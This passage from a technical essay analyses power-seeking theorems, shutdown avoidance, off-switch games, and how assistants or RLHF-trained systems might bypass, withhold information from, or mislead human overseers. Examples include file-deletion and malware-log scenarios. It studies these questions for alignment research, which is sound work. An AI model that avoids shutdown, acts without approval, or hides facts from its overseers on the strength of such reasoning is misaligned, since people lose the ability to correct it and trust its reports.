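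The shutdown result therefore requires the process to continue forever, while guarantees for myopic agents rest on the opposite assumption. An agent whose objective ends before it leaves the corridor gains nothing from the places beyond it. Anyone who applies Corollary 6.14 to an agent assumes that its objective never ends, so they can't also argue that the objective ends with the episode.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

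Trained agents seldom have optimal policies, and this can change which of two choices gives them more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the left branch has two end states, and half the available actions lead to each. The right branch has three end states, but two of them each require one specific action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it has more practical power on the left.

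Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality, and with it the need for a fully observed MDP. They treat the whole process that produces behaviour as a function p(B | θ), the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set B when the process has parameter setting θ. The setting might be the reward function that engineers use in training. The process is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ reverses every preference for A:

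$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;p(A\mid\varphi\theta)<p(B\mid\varphi\theta)$$

The counting argument then works as before. If n permutations do this and always produce distinct permissible settings, at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. This also answers the earlier paper's open question of whether more symmetries mean a stronger tendency.

A simplified Pac-Man game illustrates the idea. It has three end states: death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways. An agent that maximises utility chooses death under two of these assignments and a fruit under the other four.

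The proof doesn't use a state, a discount factor or any assumption about what the agent can see. It still requires a finite set of permutations, and applying it to a training process requires showing that the process is retargetable. This is difficult because nobody can calculate in advance what reinforcement learning would produce for every possible reward function. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning methods to be more retargetable, but they describe this as speculation.

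A program that picks an end state at random also meets the criterion, as does one that dies if its setting is 1 and survives if its setting is any number from 2 to 6. Neither seeks power in any ordinary sense. "Tends to seek power" here describes a count over settings, and the property that produces this count may be unrelated to planning.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead narrow the set of goals to those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, which they call training-compatible goals. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down. Their agent still has a definite goal and acts on it, so their setup is closer to that of the original theorems than Turner and Tadepalli's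 is.

Suppose that training never involved shutdown or ten other end states, and that the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal whatever rewards those eleven states had. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any of the other ten then turns one goal compatible with that behaviour into another. If the agent in the new situation chooses the best of the eleven, at least ten times as many compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. If training did include shutdown, and rewarded it where appropriate, the swap may produce a goal that is inconsistent with the training data, and the argument can't use that swap. Turning the count into a probability also requires that training does not favour some compatible goals over their swapped versions.

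### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, does not dispute the proofs but asks whether they support the claim behind fears of catastrophe, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent set on doing this would resist being switched off, which bears on whether anyone could stop it but doesn't show that agents would be set on doing it. POWER also measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would want to be well placed too. This objection seems right, because the model contains no people, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the tendency to keep options open extends to taking resources from others.

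Thorstad adds that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people and the rule of law. This objection is stronger against informal arguments than against the theorems. A reward function in the model covers everything the agent cares about, so the goals counted in the theorems already include ones that heavily penalize robbery.

His Dreamland example is harder to answer. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states, where the agent does something harmless such as counting sheep and from which it never returns. A large enough network contains a copy of what each room offers, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this conclusion would give designers an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown. We could reject it because a sophisticated agent would see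 little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but then the number of states on each side was also poor evidence in the original shutdown argument.

The same thing happens in the simplified Pac-Man if a modeller distinguishes ten ways of dying. The model then has ten end states with a dead player and two with a fruit, and when all the utilities differ, five-sixths of every orbit favour death. A claim about most reward functions is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that goals depend on the distinctions in the modeller's list of states. That list becomes longer when goals range over whole histories, including logs of actions.

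Thorstad's other main objection is that a swapped goal may not be one that the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse valuation belongs to the same orbit, but it does not follow that he was lucky to avoid it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create more orderings that favour crime without making him more likely to hold one. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar partly meet the objection by leaving out the goals that training excludes. How far this goes depends on how much the training leaves open. Thorstad expects that to be little for a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge and much more for a simple game-playing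 agent, which is an empirical claim that permutation arguments cannot settle.

The result about shutdown does not hold at every discount rate, so Thorstad gives the theorems too much credit by presenting it as if it did. He sets Corollary 6.14 aside to keep the mathematics simple. In the eight-state example, if one state has reward 0 and the other seven have reward 1, then at any γ strictly between 0 and 1, two of the eight placements of the 0 make shutting down strictly better than going left, and only one makes going left strictly better.

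### A weaker result that survives in finite processes

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to earlier criticism, including Thorstad's from 2024, and tries to recover what is right in the idea that agents seek power by default. It replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes and the agent cares only about those outcomes. States need not recur, there is no discounting, and the process has to end. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no region of possible utilities and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

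Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could still bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it than the other. The larger set is never worse, and each extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set under some range of utility functions. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, because the agent can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

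Survival roughly fits this pattern. If a living agent can get the same lottery by choosing to do nothing as it would get if someone destroyed it, then staying alive only adds to its options. A random agent may accept a risk of a bad outcome to reach a position with more options, if the risk is small enough.

The result weakens when the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, which is the relation Turner and colleagues use. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent chooses between a single lottery and a pair. The single lottery gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The pair consists of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), the same lottery with two outcomes exchanged, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The agent takes the single lottery if it prefers the first outcome to the second and the pair if it has the opposite preference, so the chances are even and the extra option makes no difference.

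Tarsney's positive result applies only when one option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they don't meet this condition, and he shows that no measure of power that most goals favour can rank every pair of options. He expects the positive result to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Because it compares what an agent can bring about instead of counting labels, adding more sheep-counting states to shutdown would make the two sets impossible to rank, but couldn't reverse the result. The result also holds in processes that end, so an agent with a finite task may still have reason to keep its options open, even though it falls outside Corollary 6.14.

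### Turner's later judgement

Turner later judged his results to be correct but of little practical relevance. A footnote to his paper with Tadepalli already gives an important reason. The original theorems count reward functions and assume that the agent optimises the one it has. In practice, training uses reward as a signal to adjust a network. This affects how the network generalises, but does not ensure that it will pursue reward in situations unlike those in training. Turner had argued elsewhere that capable learning methods don't necessarily produce networks that are best understood as optimising their reward function.

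If so, counting reward functions doesn't tell us how many goals trained agents might have. Even if nine-tenths of the functions in an orbit favour avoiding shutdown, a trained agent doesn't necessarily have a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding it. Retargetability avoids this objection in principle, since it concerns behaviour after training and doesn't require the agent to want reward. To apply it, though, someone would have to show that swapping rewards in training reliably swaps the outcomes that the trained agent brings about.

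## Power-seeking when goals range over histories

Before reaching that judgement, Turner found in 2021 that the counting argument doesn't require an MDP. It requires an agent that gives each outcome a number and picks, from finitely many lotteries over outcomes, the one with the highest expected value. An outcome can be a state, as in the original theorems, or everything the agent observes during a run. In the second case, the agent doesn't have to see the whole state, and its observations don't have to have the Markov property. But someone has to decide what counts as an outcome, and that decision can determine whether the tendency to stay alive is overwhelming or absent.

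### Goals about what the agent sees

In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels through a webcam for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", meaning its later choices no longer affect the image. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control until the end.

Suppose the agent's goal is a utility function over observation histories, which here are sequences of 50 images. Only one history can follow the fatal flip. After the harmless flip, the agent makes 49 more choices among 10,000 pixels. Each flip shows in the next image, so different choices give different histories, and there are 10,000^49 = 10^196 of them.

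Call the history after death h₀ and the others h₁ to h_N, where N is 10^196. A utility function strictly prefers death only if h₀ has a higher utility than every other history on this list. Swapping the utility of h₀ with that of any one of the others then gives a variant that strictly prefers survival. There are N such swaps, and they give N different variants. No two starting functions lead to the same variant, because the position of the highest utility reveals which swap produced it. Each variant that prefers death therefore has N counterparts that prefer survival, so for every utility function

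$$\text{share of variants that weakly prefer survival}\;\ge\;\frac{10^{196}}{10^{196}+1}$$

"Weakly" allows for ties, and the preference is strict if no two histories have the same utility. Turner and Tadepalli later proved the same n-to-one count for decision procedures in general.

The argument also covers a partial loss of control. If the first flip left the agent able to flip only two of the pixels, 2^49 (about 5.6 × 10^14) histories would remain. The histories open to an unrestricted agent contain about 1.8 × 10^181 separate copies of that set, so variants that favour keeping control outnumber the rest by at least that factor. Turner gives 10^182, which is too high because he rounds 5.6 × 10^14 down to 10^14 before dividing.

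The same effect occurs in computer chess. When programmers gave a chess engine an evaluation function that assigned random values to positions, versions that searched further ahead still beat versions that searched less far. The deeper versions tended to move towards positions with more legal moves, because a branch with more end points is more likely to contain the highest random number. But the engine's evaluations were random, and there is little reason to think a trained agent's goal is a random entry in a table with 10^196 rows.

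If simpler goals are more likely, the enormous ratio may disappear. Specifying one of 10^196 swaps takes about 651 bits. If each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability, a goal described as "the original, with this swap" is about 10^196 times less likely than the original. All the swapped goals together are then only about as likely as the original, and less likely still once the description includes the environment. Some swapped goals will have shorter descriptions, so the calculation doesn't refute the tendency, but it does mean that counting variants is not enough to establish it.

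### Goals that include the agent's own actions

The result changes completely if the goal ranges over action-observation histories, which record what the agent did as well as what it saw. In Turner's model, a dead agent keeps choosing pixels, and its choices no longer affect the image but still enter the history. Because the environment is deterministic, each sequence of choices gives one history, so 10^196 histories can follow either flip.

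Let D be the set of histories after the fatal flip and S the set after the harmless one. Since the two sets are the same size, we can pair each member of D with a member of S, and let φ swap the utilities within every pair. If a utility function u strictly prefers death, then

$$\max_{D}\varphi u=\max_{S}u\;<\;\max_{D}u=\max_{S}\varphi u$$

so φu strictly prefers survival. The same swap turns every variant that prefers survival into one that prefers death, and doing it twice restores the original. The two groups of variants are therefore exactly equal in number, and the tendency vanishes. The same argument works for any two first actions. Turner compares the resulting behaviour to random twitching, since a goal drawn at random from this set gives no pattern to what the agent should do.

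Goals about actions can even produce a tendency away from power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli consider the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible first moves, and suppose that all but climbing down a ladder are fatal. If the reward depends only on the first move, at least four times as many variants of the reward favour a fatal move as favour the ladder. If it depends on the screen at step 1,000, most variants favour leaving the first room, because the player can reach far more screens by leaving than by staying. Turner and Tadepalli regard goals about immediate actions as less worrying than goals about outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

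### How much the choice of outcome matters

A 2 by 2 image allows both kinds of history to be compared with the state-based goals of the original theorems. Over 50 steps, 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) observation histories can follow a harmless first flip. For the state-based version, Turner builds an MDP whose state records the image, the time step and whether the agent is alive. The agent maximises average reward and stays in its last state forever once the run ends, so only that state affects its choice.

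Death leads to one final state. Turner counts 16 for survival, one for each possible four-pixel image, so at least 16/17 of each reward function's variants weakly prefer survival. This fraction is too high if the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step. Each flip changes the number of black pixels by one, so after a fixed number of flips that number is always odd or always even. Only 8 of the 16 images have the right parity, so the guaranteed share is 8/9. If the agent could also flip nothing, it could reach all 16. The counts of histories don't need this correction, because two histories that end in the same image are still different histories.

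| What the goal is about | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Result for each goal's variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 weakly prefer survival |
| Observation history | 1 | About 3 × 10^29 | All but at most about 1 in 3 × 10^29 weakly prefer survival |
| Action-observation history | About 3 × 10^29 | About 3 × 10^29 | As many strictly prefer death as survival |

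An MDP's reward function can express only a tiny fraction of the possible preferences over histories. Turner infers that an agent with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function. The inference is reasonable for goals that someone actually draws at random, but the count is unstable. It changes across the table's three rows even though they all describe the same four pixels.

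### Hidden states

The original theorems assume that the agent sees everything. Relaxing this assumption does not necessarily weaken them, because partial observability can bring back a tendency that full observability removes.

A deterministic world is reversible if its current state determines both the previous state and the action taken in it. In such a world, anyone who could see the whole state could work out every action the agent had taken, so goals over fully observed histories are in effect goals over action sequences. If the agent always has the same number of actions available, the swap argument applies and the tendency vanishes. The pixel image on its own isn't reversible, because flipping the third and fourth pixels gives the same result in either order. A complete physical description of a room might be reversible, if every choice left some trace in the positions of the atoms.

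A recorder beside the 2 by 2 image could store every flip the agent attempts, including attempts after death. An agent that sees the recorder can produce 4^49 different observation histories after either first flip, and its possible goals divide evenly between survival and death. If a screen hides the recorder, only one observation history can follow death, and nearly all the possible goals favour survival. The screen doesn't change how the world works, but it prevents the agent from telling some of its possible futures apart, so any goal over what the agent observes must rank those futures equally.

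Hiding the state does not always have this effect. A language-model agent usually has its earlier commands in its context, so its observations include its actions even when it sees little of the server it works on.

When states are hidden, an agent can also learn about them. Tarsney argues that free information never reduces the set of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about, because the agent can always act as though it hadn't looked. This gives agents with many different goals a reason to gather information. But the argument doesn't apply to goals about observation histories, because an agent that ignores a reading has still seen it, which changes its history.

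### Random observations

Everything so far assumes that the agent's choices determine what it sees. In the server example, the latency monitor can produce a vast number of sequences of readings, but many of the differences between them are due to chance. When observations are random, each plan leads to a lottery over histories, and the theorem requires a swap that turns the lotteries available after one action into lotteries available after the other. If every plan after one action gives three histories probability 1/3 each, and every plan after the other gives two histories probability 1/2 each, no such swap exists.

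In a simple case without this symmetry, shutdown leads to one certain history, and staying on leads to a fair coin toss between two others. If one of the three histories has utility 1 and the others have 0, staying on is better in two of the three arrangements. If two have utility 1 and the third has 0, shutdown is better in two of the three. In both cases, staying on can lead to more histories, but the agent cannot choose which one occurs, and no general result favours either action.

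The philosopher Gallow studies an imaginary agent with randomly chosen desires and describes two biases that conflict in such cases. The agent is somewhat biased towards actions that give it more choices later, because more plans begin with them, and somewhat biased against actions that leave more to chance. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Suppose one action lets the agent choose later between two certain histories, while another lets it choose among several coin tosses, each with its own two possible histories. If the histories' utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent prefers the first action with probability 0.59 when the second offers two tosses and 0.52 when it offers three, but with four tosses the probability falls to 0.48, making the second action the more likely choice.

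Gallow also doubts that keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower people. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Turner's extension also requires a last step, which the original shutdown theorem did not. Without one, the agent has infinitely many possible histories, and there may be no best one. The general theorem of Turner and Tadepalli does not assume a finite environment, but they say they do not see how to apply it to a POMDP with infinitely many states. Turner suggests that finiteness may be enough in practice because a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes and plan only so far ahead. For an agent with no end point, the count would then cover only what the agent wants within the period over which it plans.

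### The dispute over unrolling

The result for action-observation histories is relevant to an objection to POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of an agent's average ability to achieve many goals. A critic asked Turner to imagine a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the graph of states "unrolls" into a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If the rewards of these states are also drawn independently from one distribution, the future has the same shape and the same distribution of rewards from every state. All states then have equal POWER, however much the student's real prospects differ between them. The critic concluded that POWER depends on arbitrary decisions about what to include in the state.

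Strictly, this holds only for a tree that never ends, which has infinitely many states. In a finite tree with two branches at each point, rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and final states where the agent stays forever, a final state has POWER 1/2 and a state one step earlier has 2/3. But the states an agent can choose between on its next move are at the same depth and have equal POWER, so the objection still holds.

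Turner replied that the modeller isn't free to choose the model, because it is determined by how the world works and how engineers encode the agent's observations and actions. He considered the suggestion that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man might really be "5 googolplex" different end states. That is a claim about the agent's encoding, and it is false for an agent whose input is the ordinary game screen. Turner accepts that if the agent did receive that many distinguishable end states, optimal policies would tend to die immediately. When another commenter objected that engineers still choose the encoding, Turner answered that a prediction about real agents should start with beliefs about which designs people will use.

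This reply covers the case where a modeller adds states only on paper. It doesn't cover Thorstad's Dreamland, a network of harmless states that designers actually build to replace shutdown. Turner has to accept, by his own rule, that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, so designers have their easy remedy.

The critic then pointed out that one can add a log of actions to any environment without changing anything else in it, and that this could hardly remove an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown. Turner agreed that once states include the log, most goals no longer tend to favor avoiding shutdown. But reward functions from the original model ignore the log, so they belong to a small, highly structured subset of the new reward functions, where the tendency remains. It disappears only when the count includes goals that value particular logs for their own sake.

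The critic also proposed giving more weight to simpler goals, because most goals that depend on the details of a log take many bits to describe. Turner was not convinced that this would restore the tendency, since a reward of 1 whenever the log begins with a chosen short list of actions is also simple, and such a reward can make any short list optimal.

Finally, the critic asked why a log should be special, since a security camera's recording could also reveal what an agent had done. Turner answered that the camera stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imagined log still records them. The critic then imagined a robot that is shut in a box instead of destroyed. The robot can still move, and the state of the box reflects each movement, but it can't influence anything outside. Each is right about his own case, and an agent that works on a computer system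 can face either situation.

### An agent with a complete log

Suppose the maintenance agent can read a complete log of its commands. The log then belongs in the model under Turner's rule, because it is part of the agent's input. Different sequences of commands therefore lead to different states, as the critic said. But whether the tendency to resist being stopped disappears depends on how someone stops the agent.

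If the engineer ends the agent's process, the log ends too. With five possible commands and 20 steps to go, stopping leaves one possible log, while continuing leaves 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13. Among goals about the final log, those that favour continuing therefore outnumber those that favour stopping by at least that factor.

The engineer could instead revoke the agent's credentials and leave the process running. This case is equivalent to the robot in the box. The agent can still issue commands, and the log records them even though they fail, so all 5^20 sequences remain possible. The swap argument therefore applies, and the tendency disappears. Randomly chosen goals about the log usually give the agent a reason to keep its process running, but no general reason to keep its credentials.

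Both counts assume that the agent values logs for their own sake, but an agent that can read a log need not value it that way. Suppose the agent either keeps its credentials or gives them up, and then issues one of two commands. With credentials, each command leaves the server in a different configuration. Without them, neither command has any effect. If the goal depends only on the server, there are three outcomes, and keeping the credentials is best in two-thirds of the variants when all three utilities differ. If the goal depends on the whole log, there are four outcomes, and keeping the credentials is best in half of the variants. If the goal combines random preferences over the server's configuration with random preferences over the log, the share falls from two-thirds towards one-half as the log gets more weight.

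Many of an operator's wishes for such an agent concern the server and depend on only a few features of the log. She may want the agent to ask before deleting anything, or to store alternate backups with different providers. These wishes depend on the past, but they treat almost all logs with the same features alike, so a count that lets each of the 5^20 logs have its own value models them poorly. She could also make obedience to a stop order one of the features that matter, and give it enough weight to outweigh anything the agent could gain by continuing. The agent would then have no incentive to resist under that goal, whatever most other goals favour.

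Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions and might, for example, dislike seeking power. Such an agent could be arbitrarily averse to any action, so no option is certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, and agents may still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This is compatible with Turner's result for action-observation histories. Tarsney adds preferences about actions to a goal about outcomes, whereas Turner counts goals that can value each combination of actions and observations independently, so there is no separate goal about outcomes to create a tendency to seek power.

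To help test whether an agent cares about its log or only about the server, engineers could give it two logs that imply the same things about the server, now and in future, and compare its choices. Just checking whether its behaviour changes when they edit the log can't settle this, because an agent that cares only about the server will also use a log entry about a recent repair as evidence of the server's condition. A consistent difference between matched logs would suggest that the agent cares about the log itself, although an imperfect agent might also react to irrelevant details of wording. If there is no difference across many such pairs, a modeller has good reason to leave the log out of the outcomes and count server states, as the original theorems do.

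## Off-switch results when the human cannot see everything

The off-switch game includes a person who might want to stop the agent, whom the power-seeking theorems leave out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the game to work out when a robot that shares her goals would let her decide whether to switch it off, and found that the answer depends on what she knows.

### The gain from deferring

Let u be the worth of the robot's proposed action to the human, with shutdown worth 0. The robot has only a probability distribution over u. If it acts at once it expects E[u], and if it switches itself off it gets 0, so the better of these is worth max(0, E[u]). If it waits, a rational human who knows u allows the action when u is positive and blocks it when u is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(0, u)], and the gain from deferring is

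$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(0,u)]-\max(0,\mathbb{E}[u])=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,u)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(0,-u)]\big\}$$

Neither term in the last bracket can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. It gains if it thinks u could be positive or negative.

Suppose the maintenance agent wants to delete some old files. There is a 0.9 chance that deleting them is worth 10 to the engineer, and a 0.1 chance that she needs one of them, in which case deleting them is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 9, because she prevents an expected loss of 2.

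This works only if her choice depends on u. If she blocked one request in ten at random, waiting would be worth 6.3, and the agent would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human who blocks at random to lightning. In a model that treats her as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities, the agent has no reason to defer.

She can make some mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability q whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 9 − 11q, which beats 7 as long as q is below about 0.18. The original paper instead assumes that she errs less when more is at stake. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

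$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(u) is the probability that she allows an action worth u, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow u. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that these normality and error assumptions are unrealistic. The simple error rate above doesn't depend on them.

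A robot that is certain of u defers only to a perfectly rational human. Designers could make it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about u. If the maintenance agent could find out for itself whether she needed the files, it could disable the switch, investigate, and get the same 9 without her.

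The proof uses the human's full observability in the term E[max(0, u)], where the maximum is inside the expectation because she knows u when she chooses. If she sees only an observation o_H, and the robot always waits, she has to choose based on E[u | o_H]. Waiting is then worth only E[max(0, E[u | o_H])], and the robot may have information that would let it do better.

### The File Deletion Game

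Garber and colleagues give an example in which each side knows something that the other doesn't. A person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, ask her, or shut down. Running the code has these payoffs:

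| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always waits. Its request then gives her no information about the kind of code, so she averages the payoffs for the two kinds. The average is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Her refusal on version 1.0 also blocks legacy code, which would have had a payoff of 3 there.

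Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The full set of possibilities, with her best response to each, is as follows:

| With legacy code, the assistant | Runs modern code | Waits with modern code | Shuts down with modern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it | 1/2 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
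| Waits | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Shuts down | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

The best joint policy bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. She responds the same way as when the assistant always waits, so the result doesn't depend on her inferring anything from the request.

The table also includes a compromise, in which the assistant shuts down when it has legacy code and asks when it has modern code. This assistant never bypasses her, and it earns 5/4. Forbidding unapproved action therefore loses 1/2 relative to the best policy, whereas requiring the assistant to always ask loses 3/4.

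If the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, always waiting earns 2, which is the most that anyone who knew both facts could achieve. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. An agent that has read thousands of lines of logs would have difficulty getting all the relevant information to an engineer who has a minute to decide.

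### Knowing more than the other player

The human doesn't need to see the whole state for the original result to hold. The assistant's observation o_A is redundant if, given the human's observation o_H, it carries no further information about the state. Proposition 4.3 of Garber and colleagues says that some optimal pair of policies then has the assistant always wait. With shutdown worth 0, this follows from

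$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\mathbb{E}[u\mid o_H,o_A])\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\mathbb{E}[u\mid o_H])\big]$$

The left side is the most that a single decision-maker with both observations could achieve, and the right side is what the human achieves alone. They are equal because o_A adds nothing to o_H.

The proposition also covers the opposite case, in which the human's observation is redundant. Some optimal pair then has the assistant never wait. This applies to an engineer who sees only a status light that the agent can also read, unless she knows something else that matters, such as what she wants. An agent that knows her preferences and sees more of the server than she does gains nothing by asking her. Most deployments probably lie between these extremes, since people know things about their own needs that an agent doesn't, and an agent working on a live system sees things they don't.

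It would be natural to expect deference to increase steadily as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant of the file game. There are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, the average payoff from running the code is −3/4, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The assistant's best policy is to wait with both types of code, which earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

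If she can see the full version number, the best joint policy is for her to refuse 1.0 and approve 1.1 and 2.0, while the assistant waits with type B and runs type A without asking. This earns (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Approving 1.1 is right for type B but wrong for type A. If the assistant asked about type A, she would block the version worth 1 and allow the one worth −2, so the assistant does better by always running type A without asking. She is better off with the extra information, but the assistant asks her half as often. Even if it had to wait every time, the extra digit would raise the payoff from 1 to 7/6.

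Taking information away from the assistant can also reduce deference. In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. When it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks her unless there are many. When it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. Expanding a limited message channel can also reduce deference. In one family of games, allowing the assistant one extra message changes its best policy from always waiting to waiting with a probability that can be arbitrarily small.

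These are existence proofs, and the paper leaves open how often such payoffs arise in practice. They show that how often an assistant asks is a poor measure of how well the arrangement works. With optimal play, more information never lowers the expected payoff, whether it makes the assistant defer more or less.

Bypassing the human is arguably harmless here, because it serves her interests by construction. Garber and colleagues respond that the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. That seems a good reason for caution, but the game itself doesn't include such errors. If the payoffs are right, the extra 3/4 is a real benefit to her, and requiring the assistant always to ask takes it away.

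Like the original, the game also assumes that there is one round, that asking does not lower the payoff, that the human is rational, and that both players share one payoff and know the rules and probabilities. In the earlier example, an agent that gains 2 from asking about the old files will stop asking if taking up her attention lowers the payoff by more than 2. Having several agents complicates the analysis further. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, find settings with two agents in which one prefers supervision more as the human becomes less rational.

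### Hiding information from the human

When an interaction lasts more than one round, the assistant may be able to affect what the human sees before she decides. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that share her goals completely. An action interferes with observations if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives her strictly more information, meaning that she could produce the poorer signal by adding noise to the richer one, but not the reverse. The paper proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere, even when the human also plays optimally.

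Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to install an update. The update contains malware with probability 0.2, and is equally likely to be fast or slow. Her assistant knows whether the update contains malware, and can send her either a test log or a blank page. The log shows whether the update is fast or slow, but doesn't reveal malware. Installing a clean update is worth 2 if it is fast and −1 if it is slow, and installing malware is worth −10. If the assistant always sends the log, even a fast update has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so she never installs anything and gets 0. If the assistant sends a blank page when there is malware and the log otherwise, and she knows this, she installs only clean, fast updates and gets 0.8 on average.

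The blank page interferes with her observations, because with the full log she would have learned more about the update's speed and nothing else would have changed. But she learns about the malware, which matters more, from the assistant's policy as a whole. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference if we compare entire policies in this way. In the example, the assistant would not need the blank page if it could send a one-word warning with the log.

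The assistant may have other reasons to interfere with what the human observes, depending on how she chooses. If she considers only immediate outcomes, the assistant may hide information to learn her preferences. For instance, it might hide the prices of two backup plans so that her choice reveals which she likes better, then use this in later decisions. The assistant no longer has this reason if she plays optimally or can tell it what she prefers.

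A human who makes random errors can also do better with less information. Suppose one option is better than another by either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and she picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + e^d) when she believes the gap is d. If she sees the true gap, she loses 0.135 on average, nearly all of it when the gap is 1. If the assistant hides the gap, she acts on the average gap of 5, almost always picks the better option, and loses about 0.03. An assistant that reasons this way would hide facts from people for their own good, and many people would object even if it improved their choices.

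Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy and the structure of the game can still form accurate probabilities about the world despite the interference, though she will be less certain. In practice, nobody has a full description of a language model's policy. An engineer who had never heard of the convention about malware might see a blank page and think the log viewer was broken.

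### Raters who see only part of the work

The assistants in these games already have the human's interests as their goal, but developers have to train a real system towards such a goal, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours, a model learns a score that explains their choices, and the system learns to obtain a high score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the system sees the full state but the people rating it don't.

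Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of states s. A rater sees observations o, has beliefs B(s | o) about what happened, and is more likely to prefer whichever sequence has the higher expected return under those beliefs. If she could see everything, enough comparisons would reveal G up to an added constant, and this is sufficient to find the best policy. If observations are a fixed function O(s) of the states, standard RLHF instead learns

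$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

This is the return that the behaviour appears to have. A system that maximises it learns to look good to the rater.

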